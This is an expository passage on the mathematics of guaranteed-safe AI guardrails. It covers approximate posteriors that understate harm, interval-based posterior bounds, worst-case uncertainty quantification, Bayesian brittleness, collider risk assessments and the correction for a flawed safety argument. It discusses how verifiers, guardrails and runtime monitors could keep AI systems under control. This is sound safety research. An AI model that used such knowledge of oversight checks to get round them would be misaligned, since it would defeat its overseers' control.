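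An approximate posterior can be close to the exact one by the usual measure of fit, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, and still greatly underestimate the probability of harm. Suppose the exact posterior gives a weight of 0.99 to networks that predict harm with probability 0.001, and 0.01 to networks that predict it with probability 0.6. The posterior probability of harm is then about 0.007. An approximation that matches the first group perfectly and omits the second has a divergence of only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01, but gives a harm probability of 0.001. A verifier could correctly prove that harm has probability at most 0.001 under the approximation, even though its probability under the exact posterior is about seven times higher.

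A proof that the approximation is close to the posterior would help, but the two would have to be very close. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of at most 0.01 guarantees only that their harm probabilities differ by at most about 0.07.

Another gap would remain even with the exact posterior. Wicker and colleagues follow a common practice of drawing new weights at every step, so their theorem is about a process whose laws can change from step to step, whereas a real puck presumably obeys the same laws throughout. Suppose half the networks predict that the puck drifts 1 cm to the left at each step, the other half predict 1 cm to the right, and the controller does not correct for the drift. An obstacle lies 30 cm to the left. If one network is right for all 50 steps, the puck has a 50% chance of hitting the obstacle. With a new network at each step, the drifts mostly cancel and the chance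 falls to about 0.0015%.

### Running a program on intervals

For some models, a verifier can bound the exact posterior without first approximating it. A *probabilistic program* describes a statistical model as a program that makes random choices and compares the results with observations. The random choices express the prior, and each run's weight is the likelihood of the observations given its choices. The posterior probability of an answer is the total weight of the runs that give that answer, divided by the total weight of all runs.

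*Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) uses the example of a lost pedestrian who starts on a road at a random distance of up to 3 km from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 km in a random direction along the road until reaching home. A step counter with a typical error of 0.1 km then shows a total of 1.1 km. The problem is to infer where the pedestrian started.

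The tool GuBPI runs the program on intervals instead of single random numbers. For example, runs that start 0.6 to 0.7 km from home and begin with a step of 0.8 to 0.9 km towards it all end after that step. Together they have a prior probability of 1/30 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1/600. The likelihood of the counter's reading, which is a probability density, is between about 0.044 (for a walk of 0.8 km) and 0.54 (for 0.9 km). These runs therefore contribute between 0.00007 and 0.0009 to the total weight. Smaller intervals would narrow this range.

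Some walks are very long, so GuBPI stops following them at a chosen depth and bounds the rest. The distance walked can only increase, so once the pedestrian has covered 1.6 km, five standard errors too far, the likelihood is at most about 0.000015 however the walk continues.

### From weights to a probability of harm

The same arithmetic applies to theories about harm. Suppose a verifier has bounded two totals, each a sum of prior times likelihood and both measured in the same small unit. A dangerous theory's total is between 1 and 2, and the total for all other theories is between 98 and 199. The dangerous theory's posterior weight is smallest when its own total is lowest and the others' is highest, and largest in the opposite case:

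1/(1 + 199) = 0.005 and 2/(2 + 98) = 0.02

If the dangerous theory gives harm a probability of 0.6 and every other theory gives it 0.001, then a posterior weight of w on the dangerous theory implies a harm probability of 0.6w + 0.001(1 − w). This probability lies between 0.0040 and 0.0130.

With a guardrail threshold of 0.01, the interval is still too wide to determine whether the exact posterior would allow the action. The guardrail could block the action because the upper limit is too high, or use more computation to narrow the interval. It could allow the action once the verifier proved that the dangerous theory's weight is below 0.015.

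A proved interval would also supply the error margin between Q and P_n that LawZero's safety argument needs.

### Errors in samplers and in other proofs

Beutner and colleagues compared their bounds for the pedestrian with the results of two standard sampling methods. Importance sampling in the software Anglican stayed within the bounds. HMC in Pyro, another widely used system, violated them, so its answer was certainly wrong. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, traced the error to an undocumented assumption. Pyro's HMC seems to require the same number of random choices in every run, but a longer walk involves more of them.

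GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute these bounds. A statistical test of the sampler was still inconclusive after 32 hours, and Beutner and colleagues estimated that a conclusive test would take more than 300 hours.

The bounds also help detect samplers that miss part of the posterior. On a model with two well-separated explanations, such samplers usually find only one. On Neal's funnel, another standard test, HMC misses some of the probability near zero. A guardrail with such a fault could overlook a dangerous theory that has substantial posterior probability.

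Programs designed to give guaranteed results can also have bugs. On three benchmark questions, GuBPI's bounds contradicted those of an earlier tool. On one, the earlier tool put the probability between 0.55 and 0.57, while GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples supported GuBPI's bounds on all three. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tools in the annual competitions for neural-network verification have repeatedly produced incorrect results.

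### Loops and leftover probability

Zaiser and colleagues have a simpler method for programs whose variables are whole numbers. They run every loop a limited number of times and add up the probability of the runs that haven't finished. Those runs could end in any outcome, so the upper bound for each outcome includes all of their probability.

Their main example is a puzzle. Someone throws a die until it shows a six, and every throw turns out to be even. How likely is it that there was only one throw? After two throws, there is a 2/3 chance that an odd number has appeared, which contradicts the observation. There is a 1/6 chance of a six on the first throw, a 1/18 chance of a six on the second after an even number, and a 1/9 chance that the game is still going. The probability of the observation is therefore at least 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 and at most 1/3. The posterior probability of a single throw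 is at least

(1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2

and at most

(1/6 + 1/9)/(2/9) = 5/4

The upper limit is useless, but after ten throws the limits are about 0.6666 and 0.6668. The exact answer is 2/3.

This method cannot bound the average number of throws, because the leftover probability might belong to extremely long games. A second method in the same paper can bound averages, though not for every program, by proving that the probability of long runs falls at least as fast as a geometric series.

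*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) combines Bayesian conditioning with certificates similar to supermartingale certificates. Its bounds cover events over a whole run, such as a variable always staying at 1, given that something else eventually happens. In one of its five small test programs, the bounds on the posterior probability were 0.26 and 0.71, and simulation gave 0.40. Rounding remains a problem. In one test without conditioning, the "certified" lower bound was 0.508, above the simulated value of 0.5.

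People also construct some proofs themselves. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025) gives rules for reasoning about Bayesian programs and applies them to five examples, including a clustering model whose posterior is intractable.

### Calculation error and the choice of prior

Guaranteed inference can remove calculation error, or at least prove a bound on it, but the theorem still depends on the prior and the likelihood. Suppose another team gives the dangerous theory ten times the prior odds. The theory's total is now between 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, and the harm probability is between about 0.030 and 0.103. This interval does not overlap the first, which ran from 0.0040 to 0.0130, but both proofs are correct. More computation would narrow each interval, but they still would not overlap.

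### The distance to a language model

Wicker and colleagues' certification took about six hours on 90 processor cores for a network with about 550 weights. A language model with 10 billion weights is about 18 million times larger. The bounds are also weaker for deeper networks. With layers of 12 neurons, the average bound fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.621 for three, although drawing more samples raised it to 0.867. The team obtained bounds for networks with up to 1,000 hidden neurons and for systems with up to 48 dimensions, but only for one step. For many steps, they have to divide the whole space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For text, even 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^500 sequences.

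GuBPI also slows down as the number of random choices grows. It took 39 seconds on a one-dimensional version of the model with two explanations and four hours on a two-dimensional version.

Large datasets are a further difficulty for a Scientist AI with an unlimited list of theories. Suppose the data are 100 coin flips, and the best theory examined so far is that the coin is fair, which gives the observed sequence a probability of 2^(−100). An unexamined theory might predict that sequence with certainty. Unless the verifier can rule this out in some other way, the unexamined theories could hold most of the posterior until their combined prior is well below 2^(−100). If the prior halves with every bit of length, the verifier would have to examine theories more than 100 bits long, and there are about 2^100 theories of exactly 100 bits. A language model's training data contain far more information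 than 100 coin flips.

Beutner and colleagues consider their tool most useful for testing inference software on small problems. Developers could test a trained predictor this way too, by running it on short programs with proved posterior bounds. An answer outside the bounds would prove the predictor wrong. Answers within the bounds would be weaker evidence that it is accurate, since it might still be wrong about problems too large for any verifier.

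## Bounds over every model that fits the known facts

A proved bound on a posterior still depends on the prior. If nobody can justify a prior, or any single model, engineers can list the facts they are willing to defend and compute the largest probability of harm under any model that fits those facts. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) developed this idea into a general method for certifying engineered systems.

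### The largest risk that the facts allow

Suppose engineers score the damage from each of an AI system's tasks between 0 and 1, and count a score of 0.5 or more as harm. All they know about the scores is that the average is at most 0.01. If harm has probability p, it contributes at least 0.5p to the average, so

P(H) ≤ 0.01/0.5 = 0.02

This is an example of Markov's inequality. No upper bound below 0.02 would be valid for every distribution that fits the facts, because the risk is 0.02 under the distribution that gives a score of 0.5 with probability 0.02 and a score of 0 otherwise.

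A Bayesian could put a prior on all the distributions that fit the known facts, but the answer would depend on the prior. Suppose the first 50 tasks all score 0. A prior concentrated on the two-point distribution still gives a risk of 0.02, while a prior concentrated on a system that never does any damage gives 0. Mixtures of the two priors give every value in between. The 50 tasks barely help to distinguish the two cases, since the two-point distribution would produce 50 zeros 36% of the time.

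Further facts can lower the bound. If the average squared score is at most 0.001, the risk is at most 0.001/0.25 = 0.004. But to prove that the risk is at most one in a million from the average score alone, the engineers would have to know that the average is at most one in two million.

Owhadi and colleagues also compute the smallest risk consistent with the facts, which is 0 in this example. They certify a system as safe if the largest risk is within the acceptable limit, and as unsafe if the smallest risk is above it. Otherwise, the facts are not enough to decide. The AI system in the example is certified as safe under a limit of 0.05 but undecided under a limit of 0.01. Real limits vary widely. They cite one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic events in aviation, and 5% for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mining.

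### A steel ball and a steel plate

Owhadi and colleagues' main example is an experiment at the California Institute of Technology in which a gun fires a steel ball, 1.8 mm across, at a steel plate. They take the gunner's point of view, so failure means the ball does not pierce the plate. The plate is between 1.5 and 2.7 mm thick, and the ball arrives at 2.1 to 2.8 km per second, up to 30° from head-on. They treat a formula for the area of the hole, fitted to 56 data points, as the real system.

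For every row of the table except the last, they assume only that thickness, angle and speed vary independently within these ranges, that the average hole area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm², and that any further assumption listed in the row holds.

| Added information | Largest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| How much each input can change the hole area, using a standard inequality | 66.4% |
| The same, using the best possible bound | 43.7% |
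| The formula for the hole area | 37.9% |
| The formula and a median angle of 15° | 36.5% |
| The formula and a median speed of 2.45 km per second | 30.0% |
| The formula and an angle that is always 30° | 28.0% |
| The formula and the full distribution of the inputs, assumed uniform | 3.8% (exact) |

The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% comes from better mathematics alone. The 28.0% bound is already the best possible under its assumptions, so only more knowledge of the inputs could narrow the gap between it and 3.8%.

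The worst case also shows what further knowledge could lower the bound. In the worst case behind the 37.9% bound, the plate has its maximum thickness 37.9% of the time and its minimum thickness otherwise. The ball always hits head-on at 2.289 km per second, just too slow to pierce the thickest plate. Tighter control of the thickness could therefore lower the bound, but a smaller maximum angle would not, because the ball already hits head-on.

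Engineers can choose experiments in a similar way, by computing which results a safe system could produce and which an unsafe one could. If the limit on failures is 30%, for example, an unsafe system could have at most 59.9% of its shots in the upper half of the speed range, so measuring a larger share would prove the system safe. If the limit is 10%, the share would have to exceed 90% to prove safety.

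Infinitely many distributions are possible, but Owhadi and colleagues prove that they need to search only those in which each input takes at most two values. They use a genetic algorithm to look for the worst case, but have no proof that it always succeeds. If it misses the worst case, the resulting bound is too low. The figure of 37.9% depends on this search, while 43.7% comes from a theorem.

### Why a small change to a prior can matter so much

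The bound of 0.02 on the risk of harm holds however much data the engineers collect, because every distribution considered has an average score of at most 0.01. If the average is instead uncertain and the engineers know only that its prior expectation is 0.01, the prior probability of harm is still at most 0.02, but the posterior probability can be close to 1.

An example with two theories shows why. The dangerous theory has a prior of 0.02 and predicts a score of 0.5 almost always. The harmless theory has a prior of 0.98 and predicts a score of 0 almost always. Suppose the first task scores 0.137, which has probability one in a million on the dangerous theory and one in a billion on the harmless one. The odds of the dangerous theory rise from 1:49 to 1,000:49, so its posterior is about 0.95. The engineers would hardly have thought about the difference between one in a million and one in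 a billion when they chose their prior.

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, derive a general formula for this effect. Let R be the largest factor by which two theories may differ in the probability they give to the data. With the numbers above and very precise data, the largest possible posterior probability of harm is

R/(R + 49)

If R is 1, the bound is 0.02, but the engineers can't learn anything from the data. The bound rises to 0.075 for R = 4 and to 0.67 for R = 100. If the theories can differ by a factor of 1.2 on each observation, R is about 9,100 after 50 observations and the bound is 0.995, so the worst case gets worse with more data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict with each other.

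Their *brittleness* theorems cover two more general situations. In the first, a Bayesian starts with a complete model and allows small changes to it. A change is small if it barely alters the probability of any event, as measured by *total variation distance*. The theorem assumes that the probability of an observation falling in an interval shrinks to zero with the interval's width, uniformly across the model, as in most models of continuous measurements. If the measurements are precise enough, then for any data, some slightly changed models give a posterior value at or above the top of the range that the original prior allowed, and others give one at or below the bottom. The precision needed depends on the size of the change but not on the number of observations.

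In the second situation, the Bayesian fixes the prior for a finite number of features, such as the average score and the average squared score, and leaves the rest open. Under weak conditions, the posterior value can again be anywhere in the quantity's full range. But Bayesian inference is robust if only finitely many outcomes are possible or only finitely many features are unknown.

### Replies from statisticians

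Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, accept the theorems but argue that they have little practical relevance, because the extreme models depend on data nobody has seen yet. They use a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a different mean. From four observations between 0.15 and 0.40, generated with a mean of 0.30, they get an ordinary posterior estimate of 0.26.

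To push the estimate above 0.99, one cuts a tiny notch at each observed value in every curve with a mean below 0.99. The curves hardly change, but Bayes' rule now eliminates all of them. Only curves with higher means remain, even though a curve with a mean of 0.99 has a probability of about 10^(−38) of producing four such low values. No statistician would propose these notches before seeing the data, and Wallstrom and Higdon think none would believe in them afterwards.

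Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data, so this objection would count against checking any range of priors. They also regard the notched models as examples of a general instability. According to *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019), stability requires controlling how much the models differ at the observed values. Total variation distance does not control this difference, because a notch can be very narrow.

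Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, objects that real measurements have finite precision, so real statistical problems are finite. The precision needed to guarantee brittleness partly supports this objection. Owhadi and colleagues quote a formula for this precision from *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), the paper that Evans reviewed. It applies to estimating an unknown average between 0 and 1 from one observation. If the prior fixes only the distribution of the average, the formula guarantees that some priors push the estimate from 0.5 to above 0.9 once the observation is precise to about one part in a million. If the prior covers the first ten moments (the averages of the score, its square and so on up to its tenth power), the guarantee needs a precision of about 10^(−44), which no instrument could reach. Estimates from less precise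 data might still be brittle, since the formula gives only a sufficient condition.

Evans also points out that a large enough class of priors makes brittleness trivial, because such a class includes priors that put all their weight on an extreme answer. He recommends checking both the model and the prior against the data.

The theorems therefore do not show that a particular Bayesian estimate is wrong. Scientist AI's prior would favour short theories, so it would give very little weight to a theory with notches at the observed values, because listing those values takes many bits. Approximation is the greater concern. Owhadi and colleagues warn that when a system repeatedly uses an approximate posterior as its next prior, later posteriors may be far off even if each approximation is close in total variation distance.

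### Posteriors when every theory is wrong

If none of the available theories is correct, then under certain regularity conditions the posterior settles on the one closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. That theory can still be very wrong about rare events. For example, a Bayesian who fits a bell curve will eventually get the mean and standard deviation right. The bell curve assigns a probability of about two in a billion to results at least six standard deviations from the mean, but the true probability could be as high as 1 in 36, about 14 million times larger. Owhadi and colleagues admit that ordinary data would quickly expose such an extreme case. A milder excess of rare events could be hard to detect, and catastrophic harms are likely to be among those events.

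Adding the right theory can correct the posterior, even if its prior is tiny. At the waterworks, giving the night-shift worker theory a prior of one in a million barely changes the overall prior, but with enough data that theory can come to hold most of the posterior probability. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in an update to *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, treat this sensitivity as a lack of robustness. The statistician Christian Hennig replied that Bayesians can avoid priors that exclude a serious contender. Owhadi and Scovel answered that when the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior has this problem. For a guardrail, this sensitivity is mostly welcome and is a reason to include more theories.

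Sometimes a simple theory is right for practical purposes, but the records contain small errors. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) gives the example of testing whether a coin is fair when recording errors turn 50% heads into 51%. If the prior gives equal weight to a fair coin and to a coin of unknown bias, then after 100,000 flips the posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million.

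Their *coarsened posterior* assumes only that the records are close to what the coin produced. With a tolerance of about two percentage points, this is roughly the same as giving the records the weight of at most 1,250 flips, however many there were. By their approximate formula, the probability that the coin is fair is then 96%. If the records show 56% heads, that probability falls to 0.4%, so the method still detects larger departures from fairness.

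The disadvantage is that some uncertainty never goes away. With the same tolerance and a uniform prior, even an endless record of harmless trials would leave an estimated risk of about 1 in 1,250. That estimate is reasonable if a similar share of the records could be wrong, but it is far too high to support a claim of 1 in a million. Whether coarsening gives robust results in general was still an open question in 2017, according to *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors*.

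### Sets of distributions and unpredictable people

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of the guaranteed-safe approach allows for this kind of uncertainty. For each state and action, the world model may return a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single one. The verifier may also return a range of values. For the damage scores, the credal set contains every distribution with an average of at most 0.01, and the verifier's range runs from 0 to 0.02.

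Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour similarly, because they doubt that a model of people could be both accurate and interpretable. Such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose *nondeterminism*, where a permissive model allows the night-shift worker several actions without assigning probabilities to them.

Suppose the risk of an overdose at the waterworks is 0.001 if the night-shift worker adds nothing and 0.4 if the worker adds chlorine by hand. If the model allows both, the bound is 0.4, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.01 blocks the action. If the engineers know that the worker adds chlorine with probability at most 0.02, the bound falls to

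0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.4 ≈ 0.009

and the guardrail allows the action.

However, this has to be the probability on nights when the AI proposes a higher dose. A worker who adds chlorine on 2% of all nights may do so whenever the sensor reads low, which is also when the AI is likely to propose a higher dose. If the two always coincide, the risk on those nights is 0.4. As with the damage scores, a fact that holds only on average may not limit the risk in a particular case.

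Worst-case bounds over large sets of models often rule out every useful action. If the engineers know nothing about the damage scores, the largest possible risk is 1. Even if they know the average, a risk limit of 0.01 blocks every task, however harmless. It may also block shutting the system down, if they know no more about the consequences of a shutdown. Computing the bounds can also take a lot of computation, as *Optimal Bounds on Nonlinear Partial Differential Equations in Model Certification* (2020) notes. Bengio's cautious theories are a compromise. They take the maximum only over models that are still plausible given the data, but determining which models those are requires a prior.

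Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using stronger models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for people. Operators can also change the system to make a useful fact true. If they lock the chlorine store at night, the worker can no longer add chlorine by hand, and the bound returns to 0.001 while the lock holds.

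## The collider risk argument and the chance that a proof's model is wrong

The waterworks bound of 0.001 holds only while the chlorine store stays locked, and a proof about the engineers' model cannot show that nobody has copied the key. Particle physicists faced a similar problem in 1999, when they tried to show that a new collider would not destroy the Earth. They calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. Debate over such numbers led to a simple formula for combining a calculated risk with the chance that the calculation is wrong.

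### A bound from exploding stars

The collider was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, where physicists planned to smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that this would produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei, absorb them and eventually consume the planet. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think such an object unlikely, but they could not rule it out.

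The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. As Dar, De Rújula and Heinz pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), this reasoning has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so a strangelet created in the collision could fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit another nucleus. Two beams that meet head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, with a fair chance of surviving. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space:

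1. Let p be the probability that one RHIC collision produces a slow strangelet.
2. Over ten billion years, cosmic-ray collisions would have left about 10^(−41) × p slow strangelets in each cubic centimetre of interstellar gas.
3. A star like the Sun forms from about 10^57 cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets on average.
4. If strangelets make stars explode, a galaxy with 2.5 × 10^10 stars would lose about 2.5 × 10^16 × p of them per year.
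5. Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed an extra 50%. So 2.5 × 10^16 × p is below 0.0025, and p is below 10^(−19).

RHIC would make about 2 × 10^10 collisions per year, which gives a risk of less than 2 × 10^(−9) per year.

Like a proved bound, this figure is only as reliable as its assumptions. For example, Dar and colleagues assume that strangelets survive collisions at speeds up to 10% of the speed of light. By their formula, lowering that limit to 1% of the speed of light would raise the bound a thousandfold, to two in a million per year.

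In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) objects to the way people used the result. He calculates that the bound still allows an expected 120 deaths over RHIC's planned ten years. Dar and colleagues had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that time the bound adds up to 1, so it is compatible with almost certain disaster. He also doubts that the figures mean much unless somebody says how confident we can be in the assumptions.

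According to Kent, the revised bounds in Brookhaven's own assessment, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, range from 10^(−5) to 2 × 10^(−11), a factor of 500,000, depending on the assumptions about how strangelets form. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), he notes that the reviewers came to accept that strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties would invalidate all the empirical bounds. They still considered the theoretical arguments for safety sufficient.

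### Several arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, raised a different fear, that its collisions would create microscopic black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the case for safety changed. CERN's 2003 report relied on Hawking radiation, a process that should make such black holes evaporate almost at once. Later work added evidence from astronomy to cover the possibility that the black holes would not evaporate.

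Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on Earth. If those collisions were just like the LHC's, the 3/n rule for harm-free trials would put the risk of one programme below about 3 in 100,000. But the difference in speed matters here too, and Ellis and colleagues therefore do not rely on this count alone. They also do not give a probability of disaster. They conclude that there is no basis for concern, using three arguments about black holes:

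- Black holes this small should evaporate.
- If they did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays produced, with no visible harm.
- If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them.

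Backup arguments help most when they do not fail together. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in one case in a million. But if they shared an assumption with a 0.01% chance of being wrong, all three would fail in at least one case in 10,000. The first two LHC arguments are connected in a way that makes them less likely to fail together. A black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation, so if Hawking radiation does not occur, black holes probably stay charged and the second argument applies.

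### The correction for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider reports to make a general point. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), which is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

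Suppose a verifier proves that an AI system causes a catastrophe with probability at most 10^(−9) in its world model. The engineers are 99.9% confident in the model, and they put the risk at 10^(−3) if the model is wrong. The overall risk is then at most

0.999 × 10^(−9) + 0.001 × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6)

This total is a thousand times the proved bound, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. Proving a bound of 10^(−12) instead of 10^(−9) would lower the total by only about 0.1%, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would cut the total by about half.

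The theorem remains true, but it bounds only the first term. The other numbers and the total are degrees of belief, so two people who accept the same proof can reasonably disagree about whether to run the system.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but if the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Correcting for possible flaws hardly matters when the risk is larger. With a proved bound of 10%, the same doubts about the model would change the total by less than 0.01 percentage points.

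Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The same reasoning can apply to LawZero's guardrail, which compares releasing an answer with withholding it. Unknown dangers affect that comparison only if they are more likely in one case than the other.

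### Theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, in its model or in its calculations. Ord and colleagues write T, M and C for the statements that each of these is good enough for the purpose, and split the probability that the argument is sound into

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

They treat calculation errors as independent of the rest, but a model is unlikely to be adequate if the theory behind it is not.

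| Part | Historical failure | Counterpart in a guaranteed-safe proof |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactive decay | The science behind the world model |
| Model | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 | The choice of states, actions and probabilities |
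| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones | The proof and the software that checks it |

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often such errors occur. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers, but under one statistical model, the estimated rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. When hospitals gave drugs, the dose was wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues suggest that an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation is not unreasonable.

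None of these figures measures the reliability of a physicist's risk assessment, let alone that of a world model for an AI system. Many of the errors were also harmless. But the point doesn't depend on the figures being accurate. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

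Computer-checked proofs can remove most of the doubt about the calculation, and they are getting easier to produce. Tegmark reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic code verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. If the theory is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model with probability 0.999 and the calculation with probability 0.998, the chance of a flaw is about 0.31%. A perfect proof checker would reduce this to 0.11%, and any further reduction would have to come from the theory or the model.

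### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar correction, applying the factor (1 − ε)^n when a world model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the factor is about 0.905. Even if a result is certain within the model, the engineers can be only about 90% confident that it holds in the real world.

Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same result if A means that the model makes no error in n steps. Then P(A) is at least (1 − ε)^n, P(X | A) is 0, and P(X | not A) is at most 1. Dalrymple and colleagues' calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error in the model as if it led to a violation.

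It also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred before. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee is slightly weaker, at 1 − nε = 0.9. This worst case occurs if the model never errs more than once in a run, because the chances then add up. At the other extreme, if a single hidden fact makes the model wrong at every step or at none, the probability of no error is 0.9999.

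A long run therefore requires a very small ε. To keep the probability of a violation below one in a million over 1,000 steps, the engineers would need an ε of about one in a billion. They could instead verify the system for ten steps at a time, which gives a probability of about 0.999 of no violation in each period. But after 100 periods the probability of no violation throughout is back to 0.905, unless they use what they observe to correct the model between periods.

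### The dispute over useful world models

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that P(A) can be high for any useful model of the real world. Jobst Heitzig, replying to Omohundro's *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024), objected that because all models are wrong to some extent, it is unclear what a proof about one guarantees.

Andrew Dickson develops this objection in an essay. Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's programme, replied to it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson's example is the software of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified that the program would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing or about whether a faulty transistor would stop the computer. Dickson also argues that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data about its initial state, and that any guarantees would cover only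 short periods. He considers rough estimates of failure rates a reasonable aim, but says advocates promise failure rates of zero.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, likes formal verification. But in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he thinks a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would.

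Ammann answers that a guarantee can be probabilistic and need not promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe made the same point in a comment on Dickson's essay. This corrects Dickson's description of the 2024 paper, but a 1% limit proved within a model still depends on the model being right.

Her more important reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. It also needs less data about the initial state. This largely answers Heitzig, since a model can leave out most of the world and still be right about the limit that matters.

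The correction formula supports Ammann here. Suppose a detailed model gives a proved bound of 10^(−9) and engineers are 99.9% confident that the model is correct. A more permissive model gives a bound of only 10^(−7), but they are 99.999% confident in it. If the risk is 10^(−3) when either model is wrong, the total risk is about 10^(−6) with the detailed model and 1.1 × 10^(−7) with the permissive one. The permissive model therefore gives about a ninth of the total risk, even though its proved bound is weaker. However, a model can become so permissive that its bound rules out every useful action, as can also happen with worst-case sets of models.

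Whether anyone can build sound and useful models of complicated systems is an empirical question, and Ammann's evidence is limited. She mentions a table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot can beat most people, but nobody has proved a limit on how far the simulation may be from reality. She considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots and a better one for domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids.

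Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that people cannot inspect.

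Both sides accept that safety work always depends on assumptions. Ammann thinks a world model has the advantage of making these assumptions explicit, so that other people can examine them. Hatfield-Dodds could reply that a list of threats does this too, with less work. Whether verification is the better use of time depends on where most of the risk comes from. It removes most of the risk if software faults are the main danger, as they may be for a well-understood machine, but more work on the proof achieves almost nothing if the main danger is that the model is wrong.

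Ammann also recommends a monitor that compares the real system with the model and switches to a cautious backup controller if they differ. The monitor would be unnecessary if the model were certain to be right. It helps by lowering P(X | not A). If it prevented nine in ten of the catastrophes that a wrong model would cause, the total in the first example would fall from about 10^(−6) to about 10^(−7), a reduction that no improvement in the proof could achieve.

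### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of a flaw

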